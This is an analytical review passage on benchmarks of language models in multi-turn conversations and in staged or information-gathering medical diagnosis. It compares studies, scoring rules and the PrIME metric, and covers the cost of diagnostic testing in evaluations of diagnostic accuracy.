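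Each of 15 models attempted each task in three ways: with the original instruction, with the instruction split into pieces and listed in one message, and with a simulated user revealing at most one new piece per turn. Accuracy was on average 39% lower, in relative terms, when the pieces came one by one than with the original instruction. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 91.7% to 70.7% in arithmetic. When the same pieces came as a single list, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction lost little information. Spreading the pieces over just two messages was enough to lower accuracy in the two models tested this way.

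Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). When the facts were spread over several turns, the good runs got 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. A model that can solve a problem over several turns can therefore still fail it on a single attempt. Minimizing the randomness of the output did not fix this.

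The design was lenient in that a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so the model couldn't later change it to a wrong one. But nobody told the models that more facts were coming, and a warning might have made them wait before answering.

Newer models do somewhat better. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026). In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues, in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, reported losses for five models on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. These are differences in score, so they aren't directly comparable with the 39% and 33%. Grok had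 the best score when it received everything at once but not the smallest loss, so a ranking on complete problems can't replace a ranking on conversations.

One possible cause of the lower scores is the model's own earlier replies, which stay in the conversation and may contain wrong guesses. When Laban and colleagues added a last message that restated all the facts, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%. It scored 90.9% when given the same list with no earlier conversation, so the earlier exchange apparently still lowered its score after the facts were restated.

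Li and colleagues tested more directly whether the model's own earlier replies lower its score. They replaced all of those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering a small part of the loss, but this average hides large effects in both directions. On tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, the change fixed 51% of failures and spoiled 15% of successes, though some of this is probably noise, since models don't repeat themselves exactly. The change helped a good deal with calling software tools and hurt with code, presumably because earlier drafts of a program contain work worth keeping. Taken together, the two experiments don't show that the replies cause the whole loss, and having the facts scattered across the conversation seems to matter as well.

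Training results suggest that answering too early also lowers scores. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, 2026) describes rewarding a model both for correct answers and for holding back when it can't yet solve the problem. Performance on the multi-turn test rose from 62.6% to 75.1%. An explicit option to wait may provide some of the same benefit without training. In *TCM-DiagCommit* (2026), a three-stage test based on the diagnostic categories of traditional Chinese medicine, models could choose whether to commit to an answer. They committed in at most 14% of cases at the first stage but in 84% to 97% at the last, where about three-quarters of their commitments were wrong. Average accuracy had risen only from 19.2% to 27.3%. The models seem to have committed because they had more facts, whether or not those facts had helped them much.

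*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found that document search improved answers without removing the multi-turn loss, and that splitting a question into conversational pieces changed which documents the search retrieved. A clinical assistant that searches guidelines could therefore go wrong during the search, before it reasons about the patient.

We can't use these figures to estimate how much accuracy a model loses when a doctor keeps one chat open from triage to scan, because the tasks are too different. But the figures are a reason to test that use separately from one where the doctor pastes in a fresh, complete summary each time.

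One medical result points the other way. In ER-Reason, the emergency-department test, seven of eight models chose the right final diagnosis more often when they got the evidence in steps than when they got it all at once. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 70.1% with steps and 61.9% without. But in the stepwise version, Mehandru and colleagues also had the models rate how each finding changed the likelihood of each candidate disease and then rank the candidates. The two versions therefore differed in the task as well as the delivery, and rating and ranking the diseases may have raised scores more than the steps lowered them.

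### Correct diagnoses that are later abandoned

A model that names the right disease at one stage and the wrong one at the next has sometimes done exactly what it should, even though the change looks like a blunder. In the invented clinic, the perfect diagnostician starts by answering A for everyone and changes to B when the finding is present. Out of 100 patients, this corrects 21 diagnoses and spoils 10 that were right. The net gain of 11 raises accuracy from 50% to 61%, and the diagnostician cannot achieve it without the 10 losses.

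Some abandonment of correct answers is therefore to be expected, and a count of it means little without a count of corrections. *Adaptive Sequence Modeling for Progressive Emergency Medical Service Protocol Prediction* (2026) indicates the scale in a different kind of system, a series of trained predictors that choose the treatment protocol for an ambulance crew as information comes in. There, 10.7% of the errors at the fifth stage and 11.7% of those at the sixth were on records that a predictor at an earlier stage had ranked correctly. Nobody could recover all of these in practice, because that would require knowing which earlier answer to trust.

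The staged medical studies mostly report totals, which don't show how many diagnoses changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right between stages. Leftdoctor GPT fell from 25 correct COPD diagnoses to 23, so it abandoned at least two correct diagnoses, but it could have abandoned five and corrected three.

ER-Reason comes closer to separating reasonable changes of mind from bad ones because physicians rated each new finding. Within its cases, the models' accuracy fell as evidence accumulated. More facts can't lower the highest achievable accuracy, so if the standard for a correct answer stayed the same at each step, the fall came from how the models handled the evidence. Mehandru and colleagues think early mistakes in the ranking carried forward.

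The models also received the physicians' explanations of why each finding mattered, with no new facts about the patient. GPT-5.2 Thinking's score rose from 70.1% to 85.6% with the explanation for the current step, and to 88.1% when it had the earlier explanations as well. Some explanations came close to giving the answer. In one, the physician said outright that a pulmonary embolism was the least likely diagnosis. The higher scores are therefore not strong evidence that the model could do that much better than it did alone.

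## Two 2026 diagnosis studies that reached opposite conclusions

In April 2026, two teams working mainly in Boston published studies in which language models diagnosed patients stage by stage, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reported in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*) that 21 models did worst at the start of a case, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions about what might be wrong. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) reported in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*) that a model beat doctors at emergency triage, when both had the least information.

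Both studies tested OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, so the choice of models can't fully explain their opposite conclusions. Differences in the questions and in how the answers were marked explain much of the conflict.

### Twenty-nine textbook cases

Rao and colleagues took their cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work that includes interactive cases for professionals. Each case opens with the patient's history, symptoms and physical examination. The reader then answers questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment, and receives new results along the way. Other questions cover miscellaneous medical knowledge. For each question, the reader ticks every option that applies.

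The 21 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, and ranged from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model went through every case three times, in a conversation that kept its earlier answers, for a total of 16,254 responses. A model that failed the differential question still moved on to the next set of facts. The researchers switched off web search and left optional reasoning settings off to assess the base models.

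Medical students graded the responses, one student per response, by matching the model's text to the options in the manual's answer key. A response earned full credit only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. The *failure rate* is the share of questions on which a model did not earn full credit.

Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. Failure rates were highest for differential diagnosis and lowest for final diagnosis. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports failure rates above 80% for every model on differential diagnosis and below 40% on final diagnosis.

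The publicity made the contrast look larger. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, announced in *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed at the differential more than 80% of the time. These two figures almost certainly come from different marking rules. If every model had got more than 90% of final diagnoses fully right, all the failure rates would have been below 10%, and there would be no reason to describe them as below 40%. The 90% looks like accuracy with partial credit, while the 80% is a failure rate without it.

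Peter Attia MD's *clinical performance of ai models*, a commentary on the study, gives figures for a fairer comparison. With partial credit, the models scored about 75% on differential diagnosis and roughly 85–95% on final diagnosis and management. Without partial credit, they got fewer than 20% of the differentials fully right and more than 60% of the final diagnoses. The models did worse on the differential under both scoring rules, but the gap was 10 to 20 points with partial credit and more than 40 without it.

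### Seventy-six emergency patients

One of the six experiments by Brodeur and colleagues conflicts with the first study. It used the records of 76 real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the article, describes the method in more detail. The researchers chose patients at random from two weeks of emergency arrivals who were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care.

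The researchers cut off each record at three points. The first version, from triage, contained the patient's age, sex, complaint and vital signs, along with a nurse's note, an urgency rating and a presumptive diagnosis. The second added the emergency doctor's notes and reasoning, laboratory results and imaging reports. The third added the notes from admission, including the admitting doctor's assessment and plan.

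Two attending physicians in internal medicine, o1 and GPT-4o each wrote a differential diagnosis at each point, and software reduced every answer to a plain list of at most five diseases. Two other internists, who had read the whole record and settled on the final diagnosis, graded the lists from 0 to 5 on the Bond scale without knowing who had written them. A list passed if it scored 4 or 5, which meant that it contained the right diagnosis or something very close. The blinding worked well, since one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94% when asked whether a list came from a person or a model.

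| Share of lists that passed | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The researchers describe the gap between o1 and the physicians as widest at triage, but this is true only for the first physician. o1 led that physician by 9 patients at triage, 8 at the second stage and 2 at admission. It led the second physician by 13, 15 and 9. Across both physicians, its lead was about the same at the first two stages and half as large at admission. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages.

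Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one patient with a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease. The model found this history in the records and correctly suspected that lupus-related heart inflammation explained the patient's condition. Some of the model's advantage may come from finding such details in the notes.

The other five experiments used written cases and mostly o1-preview, an early version of the model:

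- On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, its list included the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time, and its first choice was right 52% of the time.
- On 20 virtual patients at four stages each, it got a perfect score for presenting its reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, against 28 of 80 for attending physicians.
- On five cases about managing a patient's care, its median score was 89%, against 34% for physicians with ordinary resources and 41% for physicians with GPT-4.
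- On six diagnostic cases that nobody has ever published, its median was 97%, against 74% for physicians with ordinary resources. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance.
- On estimating the probability of disease before and after a test, it was about as good as GPT-4, and clinicians' estimates varied much more.

### How strict marking gets to 80%

Suppose a question lists $n$ conditions and a model judges each one correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. It gets the whole question right with probability $p^n$ and fails with probability $1-p^n$. With ten conditions and 85% accuracy on each, $0.85^{10}\approx 0.20$, so the model fails about 80% of the questions.

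| Options per question | Failure rate at 75% per option | At 85% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 48% | 19% |
| 6 | 82% | 62% | 26% |
| 8 | 90% | 73% | 34% |
| 10 | 94% | 80% | 40% |

Rao and colleagues' article doesn't give the number of options per question, so ten is an assumption, but the argument doesn't depend heavily on it. If the models judged about 75% of options correctly, in line with their partial-credit score, six options would be enough to produce a failure rate above 80%.

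Independence is also an assumption, and probably a false one. If a model's mistakes cluster in a few hard questions, it gets more of the others fully right. In the extreme, a model averaging 75% could answer three-quarters of the questions perfectly and get every option wrong in the rest, so it would fail only 25% of them. The reported failure rates were too high for that. If the average mark was 75% and at most a fifth of answers were perfect, the failed answers must have averaged at least 69%, so most of them were lists that were largely right.

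The case of the woman with the pulmonary embolism shows how the same answer can get very different scores under different rules. After giving her history and examination, a question could list ten conditions, four of which can't be excluded according to the answer key: an embolism, pneumonia, a heart attack and a collapsed lung. Suppose a model ticks the first three but also ticks asthma and a panic attack. It scores 70% if the tester marks each option separately, because it got seven of the ten right. It scores 75% if the tester counts only how many of the four it found, and 0% under the all-or-nothing rule. Under the rule in the *Science* study it passes, because its list contains the embolism.

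The wording of the question also matters. In MSD Manuals' *74 YO Woman with an episode of confusion*, the reader has to choose the "common and/or dangerous" diagnoses that the history and examination can't exclude. In Merck Manuals' *Dyspnea and Back Pain in a 24-yr-old Man*, the reader has to choose every listed diagnosis that can't be excluded. A rare and mild condition might therefore belong in the second answer but not in the first. Doctors also have to judge how unlikely a disease must be before they can exclude it, and two good doctors could easily disagree about one option in ten.

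*Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* (Rao, Pang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same group, used the same series of cases but marked more leniently, giving ChatGPT a point for each option on which it matched the key. ChatGPT scored 60.3% on differential diagnosis and 76.9% on final diagnosis. The comparison with the newer models' 75% is rough, since the earlier study used 36 cases and removed every question with an image, but it suggests progress that an 80% failure rate doesn't show.

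Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, measured the share of correct options that each of three models selected, again on 36 cases from the manual. Differential diagnosis was no longer the weakest stage. GPT-4o found 71.1% of the correct differentials but only 30.8% of the correct tests. The design may partly explain this, because they supplied the right answers to earlier questions before asking the next one. Their main measure also has the opposite fault to the all-or-nothing rule, since a model that selects every option scores 100%. They therefore reported separate figures that take wrong selections into account.

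### Two things that changed at once

Rao and colleagues interpret the low differential scores as a problem with handling uncertainty. They write that clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine them, while models "collapse prematurely" onto one answer. The failure rate can't show whether models do this, because listing too many conditions counts as a failure just as listing too few does.

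Their design also can't separate the effect of having few facts from the effect of the question. At the first stage, the model has little information and must decide which of several conditions to keep. Once it has the test results, it must name the disease. A final diagnosis is usually one disease, so a model that picks it has automatically left out the wrong options. If models do worse at the first stage, the cause could be missing information or a question that requires many more separate judgments. A tester could find out which by also asking for the single most likely disease at the start and for everything that still can't be excluded at the end.

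Missing information doesn't explain the result either, although it normally limits early scores. A correct answer to the differential question lists the diagnoses that the facts *so far* can't exclude, so a perfect diagnostician who agreed with the answer key would score 100%. The *Science* study instead scores answers against the disease the patient turned out to have, which nobody could name every time from a triage note.

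### The area of a five-sided plot

A model can have high average accuracy while being poor at one part of the job, so Rao and colleagues proposed a summary score called PrIME-LLM, the Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs. To calculate it, they plot a model's accuracy in the five domains along five spokes, join the points, and divide the enclosed area by the area a perfect model would cover.

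Neighbouring spokes are 72 degrees apart, so the triangle between two spokes with scores $a$ and $b$ has an area of $\tfrac12ab\sin 72^\circ$. The constants cancel in the division, which leaves

$$\text{PrIME}=\frac{s_1s_2+s_2s_3+s_3s_4+s_4s_5+s_5s_1}{5}$$

A model that scores 0.88 in every domain gets $0.88^2\approx 0.77$. It has no weak domain at all, yet it loses 11 points.

This squaring accounts for most of the apparent extra spread between models in the new score. The models' accuracies ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, and their squares range from 0.66 to 0.81. The reported PrIME scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. The researchers took the wider spread as a sign that raw accuracy obscures important differences in reasoning, but squaring numbers in this range makes the gaps between them about 1.7 times as wide without adding any information. Accuracy and PrIME also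 ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

The formula's result also depends on the order of the spokes. A model with scores of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.65, but the same scores in the order 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1 give 0.60.

There is a stranger consequence. Write each score as the mean $m$ plus a deviation $d_i$, and the formula becomes

$$\text{PrIME}=m^2+\frac{d_1d_2+d_2d_3+d_3d_4+d_4d_5+d_5d_1}{5}$$

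The second term is positive when weak domains are next to each other. The model with 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 has a mean of 0.8, and a model with 0.8 in every domain gets only 0.64. The uneven model therefore beats the balanced one with the same average, although the score is meant to rank the balanced one higher.

For real models the effect is small. In Rao and colleagues' regression, differential diagnosis scores are on average 8 points below diagnostic testing scores, while final diagnosis is 13 points above testing, miscellaneous questions 8 above and management 5 above. A model that followed this pattern and scored 0.83 on testing would have a PrIME score of 0.75, which is also the square of its mean score. Reordering the spokes would change its PrIME score by less than 0.01. In practice, PrIME is close to squared accuracy, and the weak differential scores have little effect on it beyond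 lowering the average.

The size of the scores confirms that they include partial credit. Grok 4 scored 0.78 overall. Without partial credit, its failure rate would have limited its differential score to 0.20, and its overall score to 0.68 even with perfect scores everywhere else.

A geometric mean would serve the intended purpose better. It gives the lopsided model 0.76 in any order and the balanced one 0.80. Publishing the lowest domain score next to the average would also work and be easier to understand.

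### The case for marking strictly

The researchers' aim is still reasonable despite these faults. TechTarget quotes the senior author, Marc Succi, calling the differential "the most important part of medicine". If a doctor never considers an embolism, she won't order the scan that would find it. With partial credit, a model that judges nine out of ten options correctly and omits only the embolism earns 90%, so an average can hide a mistake that could kill the patient. The all-or-nothing rule counts that answer as a failure.

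There is also good reason to penalise extra answers, because a rule that rewards only what a model includes would encourage expensive recommendations. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises a comparison on 200 cases in which the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those that physicians recommended.

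Rao and colleagues also argue that tests that reward only the final answer encourage models to take shortcuts, and that a clinician needs to be competent at every step. They present the failure rate as a measure of reliability to read alongside the other scores. They write that their results reflect baseline performance rather than the best the models could do.

The rule treats all mistakes alike. An answer fails whether it omits the embolism or adds an unnecessary diagnosis of panic attack. Chai and Zomorrodi recommend marks weighted by clinicians, so that missing a critical condition lowers the score more than missing a minor one. Brodeur and colleagues' *Science* study used a measure of this kind in its experiment with virtual patients, the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses on the first list. This measure comes closest to Rao and colleagues' concern, and o1-preview's median of 92% was not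 significantly better than the results for GPT-4, attending physicians or residents.

Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026) includes an assessment by Susana Manso García, a general practitioner. She praised the study's design and the number of models tested, but noted that student markers introduce some subjectivity, that the models may have seen the published cases in training, and that few people have validated PrIME. She also thought that testing the models without outside tools could underestimate how they would do in a fuller system.

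### Objections to the *Science* study

Much of the criticism concerned the headlines. You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* points out that the physicians in the emergency experiment were internists, so the result doesn't show that a model beats emergency doctors at their own work. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning, notes that the participants were writing second opinions from a record, not making decisions in real time or managing a patient. Brodeur and colleagues accept this, calling the experiment a proof of concept and noting that emergency decisions are often more about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next than about naming the disease.

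The choice of patients may matter more. Everyone in the sample was ill enough to be admitted to hospital, but a triage nurse also sees people with indigestion and pulled muscles who go home the same day. A model that tends to diagnose serious disease would do better on this sample than on the full range of patients at triage. We don't know whether o1 has that tendency, because the study included no patients who were sent home.

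The records also contained other people's diagnostic work. Even the triage version included a presumptive diagnosis, and by admission everyone could read the admitting doctor's assessment. The comparison is still fair because the physicians and the models saw the same text, but o1's 67.1% doesn't measure how well it would do with only a patient's complaint and vital signs. Access to the admitting doctor's assessment might also explain why the gap narrowed at that stage.

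With 76 patients, each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The two physicians differed by 9 points at admission, so a different pair could have given a noticeably different baseline. The two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time before they reconciled their disagreements. The graders had also decided the correct diagnoses, and any mistakes in that answer key could still distort the scores even though blinding protects against favouring the model.

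The researchers became more cautious between versions. They described the performance as "superhuman" in the preprint's title and conclusions, but dropped the word from the title in *Science*.

### What could explain the conflict

| | Rao and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues, emergency experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 29 published teaching cases | Records of 76 hospital patients |
| Early question | Which listed conditions can't be excluded? | What might this patient have? |
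| Correct answer | The manual's answer key | The disease the patient turned out to have |
| To pass | Every correct option and no wrong one | One diagnosis that is right or very close |
| Models | 21, with optional reasoning off | o1 and GPT-4o |
| Compared with | Each other | Two internists |

The question and the marking rule could together account for nearly all of the difference in the scores. A model can include the right disease in two-thirds of its lists but match a complete answer key less than a fifth of the time. A triage test described below shows that answer format can change a result even when the case stays the same, so ticking boxes and writing a list may test slightly different abilities.

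The type of case probably pushes scores in the other direction, because teaching cases are tidy and the models may have read them before, so scores on them should be higher than on hospital records. Model settings are a weaker explanation. Leaving reasoning off may have held back some of the newer models, but o1 always reasons, and it also failed more than 80% of the differential questions.

The two studies don't disagree about how models compare with doctors. Rao and colleagues tested no clinicians and state that their study can't show whether models are better or worse than clinicians. An 80% failure rate on the differential questions would be a serious weakness if internists failed 50% of them on the same 29 cases under the same rule, but impressive if internists failed 95%.

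A more recent comparison shows how much the scoring rule can affect a model's lead over doctors. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Satalkin, 2026) tested a system called Doctorina and eight physicians on 150 synthetic primary-care consultations in Polish. When only the first diagnosis counted, Doctorina led by 25 percentage points (82.0% to 57.0%). Under a looser measure that also gave credit for matching the reference list of alternatives, the lead fell to 12 points (97.3% to 85.0%).

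Neither of the April studies can settle the dispute, because each lacks the results needed to compare it with the other. Rao and colleagues could supply some of these results without running new tests. They already have thousands of responses to the differential questions and know each patient's final diagnosis, so they could count how often a model's first answer included it. Testing doctors on the same cases would take more work, but it is the only way to learn whether the models' incomplete lists are worse than the ones doctors write.

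## When the model or a lay user has to supply the missing information

In both April studies, someone had already chosen the facts the models read. In an information-gathering test, the model has to choose what to find out. The tester hides the patient's record and shows only an opening line, such as "a 46-year-old woman who can't catch her breath". The model then asks about her history, requests an examination or orders a test. A program looks up the answer in the record, or a second language model plays the patient and answers. The model chooses when to stop and give a diagnosis, which the tester compares with the one in the record.

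A model could miss the woman's embolism by never asking about her legs, by ordering the wrong scan, or by settling on pneumonia after two questions. It could also collect every relevant fact and still draw the wrong conclusion. To tell these failures apart, testers need a log of the model's requests as well as its final answer. Let $r$ be the share of cases in which the model obtains the deciding facts, $a$ its accuracy when it has them and $b$ its accuracy when it doesn't. Then

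$$\text{score when asking}=r\,a+(1-r)\,b$$

A model with $a=90\%$ and $b=20\%$ that obtains the deciding facts in half the cases scores 55%. It could raise its score to 90% by asking better questions, without any new medical knowledge.

### Oral examinations for models

Medical schools use the *viva voce*, an oral examination in which the student must ask for the facts of a simulated case. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six models this way. The cases came from published case reports, 990 of which passed a doctor's review (the abstract gives 1,152). Each model questioned and examined the patient, gave a provisional diagnosis, ordered blood tests and scans, and gave a final diagnosis. For comparison, each model also made a diagnosis from the full case. The table shows how often each model's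 first-choice diagnosis was exactly right.

| Model | Before ordering tests | After ordering tests | With full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 35% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 32% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12% | 23% | 61% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 10% | 16% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8% | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 | 10% | 21% | 47% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 69% to 35% when it had to ask for the missing information. Grok 3 Mini ranked fourth with full information but last when it had to ask.

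The formula gives a rough estimate of how often Gemini obtained the deciding facts. If it was right 69% of the time with them and never without them, it obtained them in about half the cases. If it guessed correctly 17% of the time without them, as it did before ordering tests, it obtained them in about a third. Both estimates ignore the accuracy that models lose when facts arrive over several turns, so the true figure may be higher.

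Another language model attributed 348 of the failures to considering the wrong diseases, 291 to stopping too early and 90 to inadequate tests. Physicians and medical students make similar errors when they gather information.

The drop probably overstates how much worse the models do when they have to ask for information. Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen these case reports in training, and a model can recognise a full report more easily than an opening line. The examiner program also returned normal values for standard blood tests that the report didn't mention, though the patient's actual results may have been abnormal. Each model took the examination only once.

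### What a question is worth

A model that asks many questions may still learn little. One way to value a question is by how much uncertainty its answer should remove:

$$\text{gain}(q)=H(D)-\sum_x P(x)\,H(D\mid x),\qquad H(D)=-\sum_d P(d)\log_2 P(d)$$

Here $d$ runs over the possible diagnoses and $x$ over the possible answers to question $q$. If an embolism and pneumonia are equally likely, the uncertainty $H(D)$ is 1 bit. Suppose again that 40% of embolism patients and 4% of pneumonia patients have a swollen calf. Asking about the calf reduces the uncertainty by about 0.15 bits on average. The average is small because the answer is usually no, which barely changes the probabilities, although a yes would be very informative.

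Wong and colleagues, who ran the masking experiments described earlier, built a system that chooses questions by a version of this rule that gives little weight to distinguishing closely related diseases. In one case, a 50-year-old man had severe lower chest pain. A model questioning him in the ordinary way kept asking about his heart, lungs and blood vessels, and diagnosed a heart problem. The new system asked whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had vomited or been drinking, and correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas.

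When all six categories of facts were hidden, the system was right 26.9 percentage points more often than a model that asked no questions. It beat ordinary questioning by only 5.7 points, so most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. The simulated patients gave clear answers, one fact at a time, whereas real patients may be vaguer or contradict themselves.

In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested how much information 32 models requested in 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The cases were presented in three rounds, from the first appointment to long-term treatment, and the models could request one item per turn. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1% across diagnosis, alternative diagnoses and treatment. On average, the models obtained about 57% of the available information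 in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when the genetic results that determine treatment became available.

Models that obtained more information also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69. The researchers conclude that the main limit is information-seeking, not medical knowledge. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because they report no run in which the models received the complete file, and a better model may both ask for more and know more. The third round also required a more exact diagnosis, down to the genetic subtype, so asking for less information is not the only reason scores were lower there.

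The models' written reasoning met a published threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning in 91% of the graded evaluations, even though the models often missed the full diagnosis. A model can reason soundly from the facts it has without having ordered a decisive test.

### Microsoft's benchmark and the price of a test

If medical tests are free, a model can order all of them, and an information-gathering benchmark again measures only how well the model reads the information it is given. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, July 2025) presents a Microsoft benchmark that charges the model for the information it requests. Its 304 difficult cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each begins with two or three sentences about the patient. A visit costs $300 however many questions the model asks, and test prices come from a US health system's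 price list.

A gatekeeper, the language model o4-mini, has the whole file. It answers specific requests and refuses vague ones. In early trials, it replied "Not Available" when the file had no result for a test. That reply revealed which tests the original doctors hadn't thought worth running, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. However, the gatekeeper knows the diagnosis when it invents results, so subtle hints remain possible.

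| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel, without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In the MAI-DxO panel, one model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diseases, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper options and a fifth checks the work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked whether the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

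The budgeted panel was about as accurate as o3 alone and cost less than a third as much. Results from the plain prompt therefore underestimated how cheaply the same model could investigate a case, which is a failure of elicitation.

The comparison with physicians is weaker. The 21 participants practised in the US or UK and had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because the answers were online. At work, they could look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The 20% therefore measures how often generalists working from memory solved cases that a journal chose for their difficulty, and it is a poor guide to how often a hospital would get them right.

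The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. This doesn't explain the gap, since the models tended to do better on the newest cases. A more serious limit is that every patient was ill, so the benchmark can't measure how often a system would diagnose disease in healthy people.

### The same hospital records two years later

In an influential early study, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested models on 2,400 real cases of abdominal pain from MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records. All the patients had appendicitis, diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel), or an inflamed gallbladder or pancreas. The models started with the history of the illness and had to request everything else.

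Llama 2 Chat fell from 58.8% with full information to 45.5% when it had to gather the information itself, OASST from 67.8% to 54.9%, and WizardLM from 65.1% to 53.9%. WizardLM requested a physical examination for only 64% of patients, although every guideline calls for one. But these models also struggled with the mechanics of the test. They tried to use a nonexistent tool once every two to five patients, and often couldn't tell whether a blood result was above or below the normal range printed beside it.

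All three models were versions of Llama 2, because the rules on the data prohibited sending it to companies such as OpenAI. The results are now mainly of historical interest, and later work on the same database shows how much has changed.

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026), an agent called MIRA questions a simulated patient and chooses from more than 85,000 options for tests, drugs and procedures. On 311 cases covering eight diseases, it made the right diagnosis 87.8% of the time. Four board-certified physicians working under the same conditions scored 78.1%, and a group made up mostly of doctors in training scored 71.1%. MIRA also requested a physical examination more often than the board-certified physicians (97.1% against 87.8%).

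Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, including Hager, rebuilt the original benchmark in *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) with 10,000 patients and 19 diseases. The model has to specify which body system to examine or which test to run. The larger models scored 82–88% when they had to gather the information themselves and 87–90% when they were given all of it. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% and 88.7%, respectively.

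The small difference between those figures doesn't prove that having to ask barely lowers scores, because the full-information scores come from the original four diseases and the asking scores from all 19. The models also received the names of the 19 diseases, which gave them a rough idea of what to look for. Still, the smallest model, Qwen3.5 2B, scored 82.0% with full information and only 51.3% when it had to ask, and it often repeated requests or formatted them incorrectly. That fits Hu and Frank's finding that extra demands in a test tend to hurt smaller models more.

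Simulated patients based on hospital records are also easier to question than real patients. MIRA's simulated patient answers from a history that a doctor had already taken and written down. Schwethelm and colleagues note that discharge summaries may leave out distracting observations and rejected explanations. The model therefore benefits from the doctor's earlier decisions about what to include.

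### Deciding, asking or handing over

A clinician who doesn't know enough can also refer the patient to someone else. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models this option. They presented each of 50 synthetic cases with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its facts, making 200 situations. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. Yang and Wu didn't tell them how much of the case was hidden.

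At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis 92% of the time once it had three-quarters of the facts. Qwen 3.8 asked for more information in 80% of situations when it had a quarter of the facts, and in half of situations when it already had all of them.

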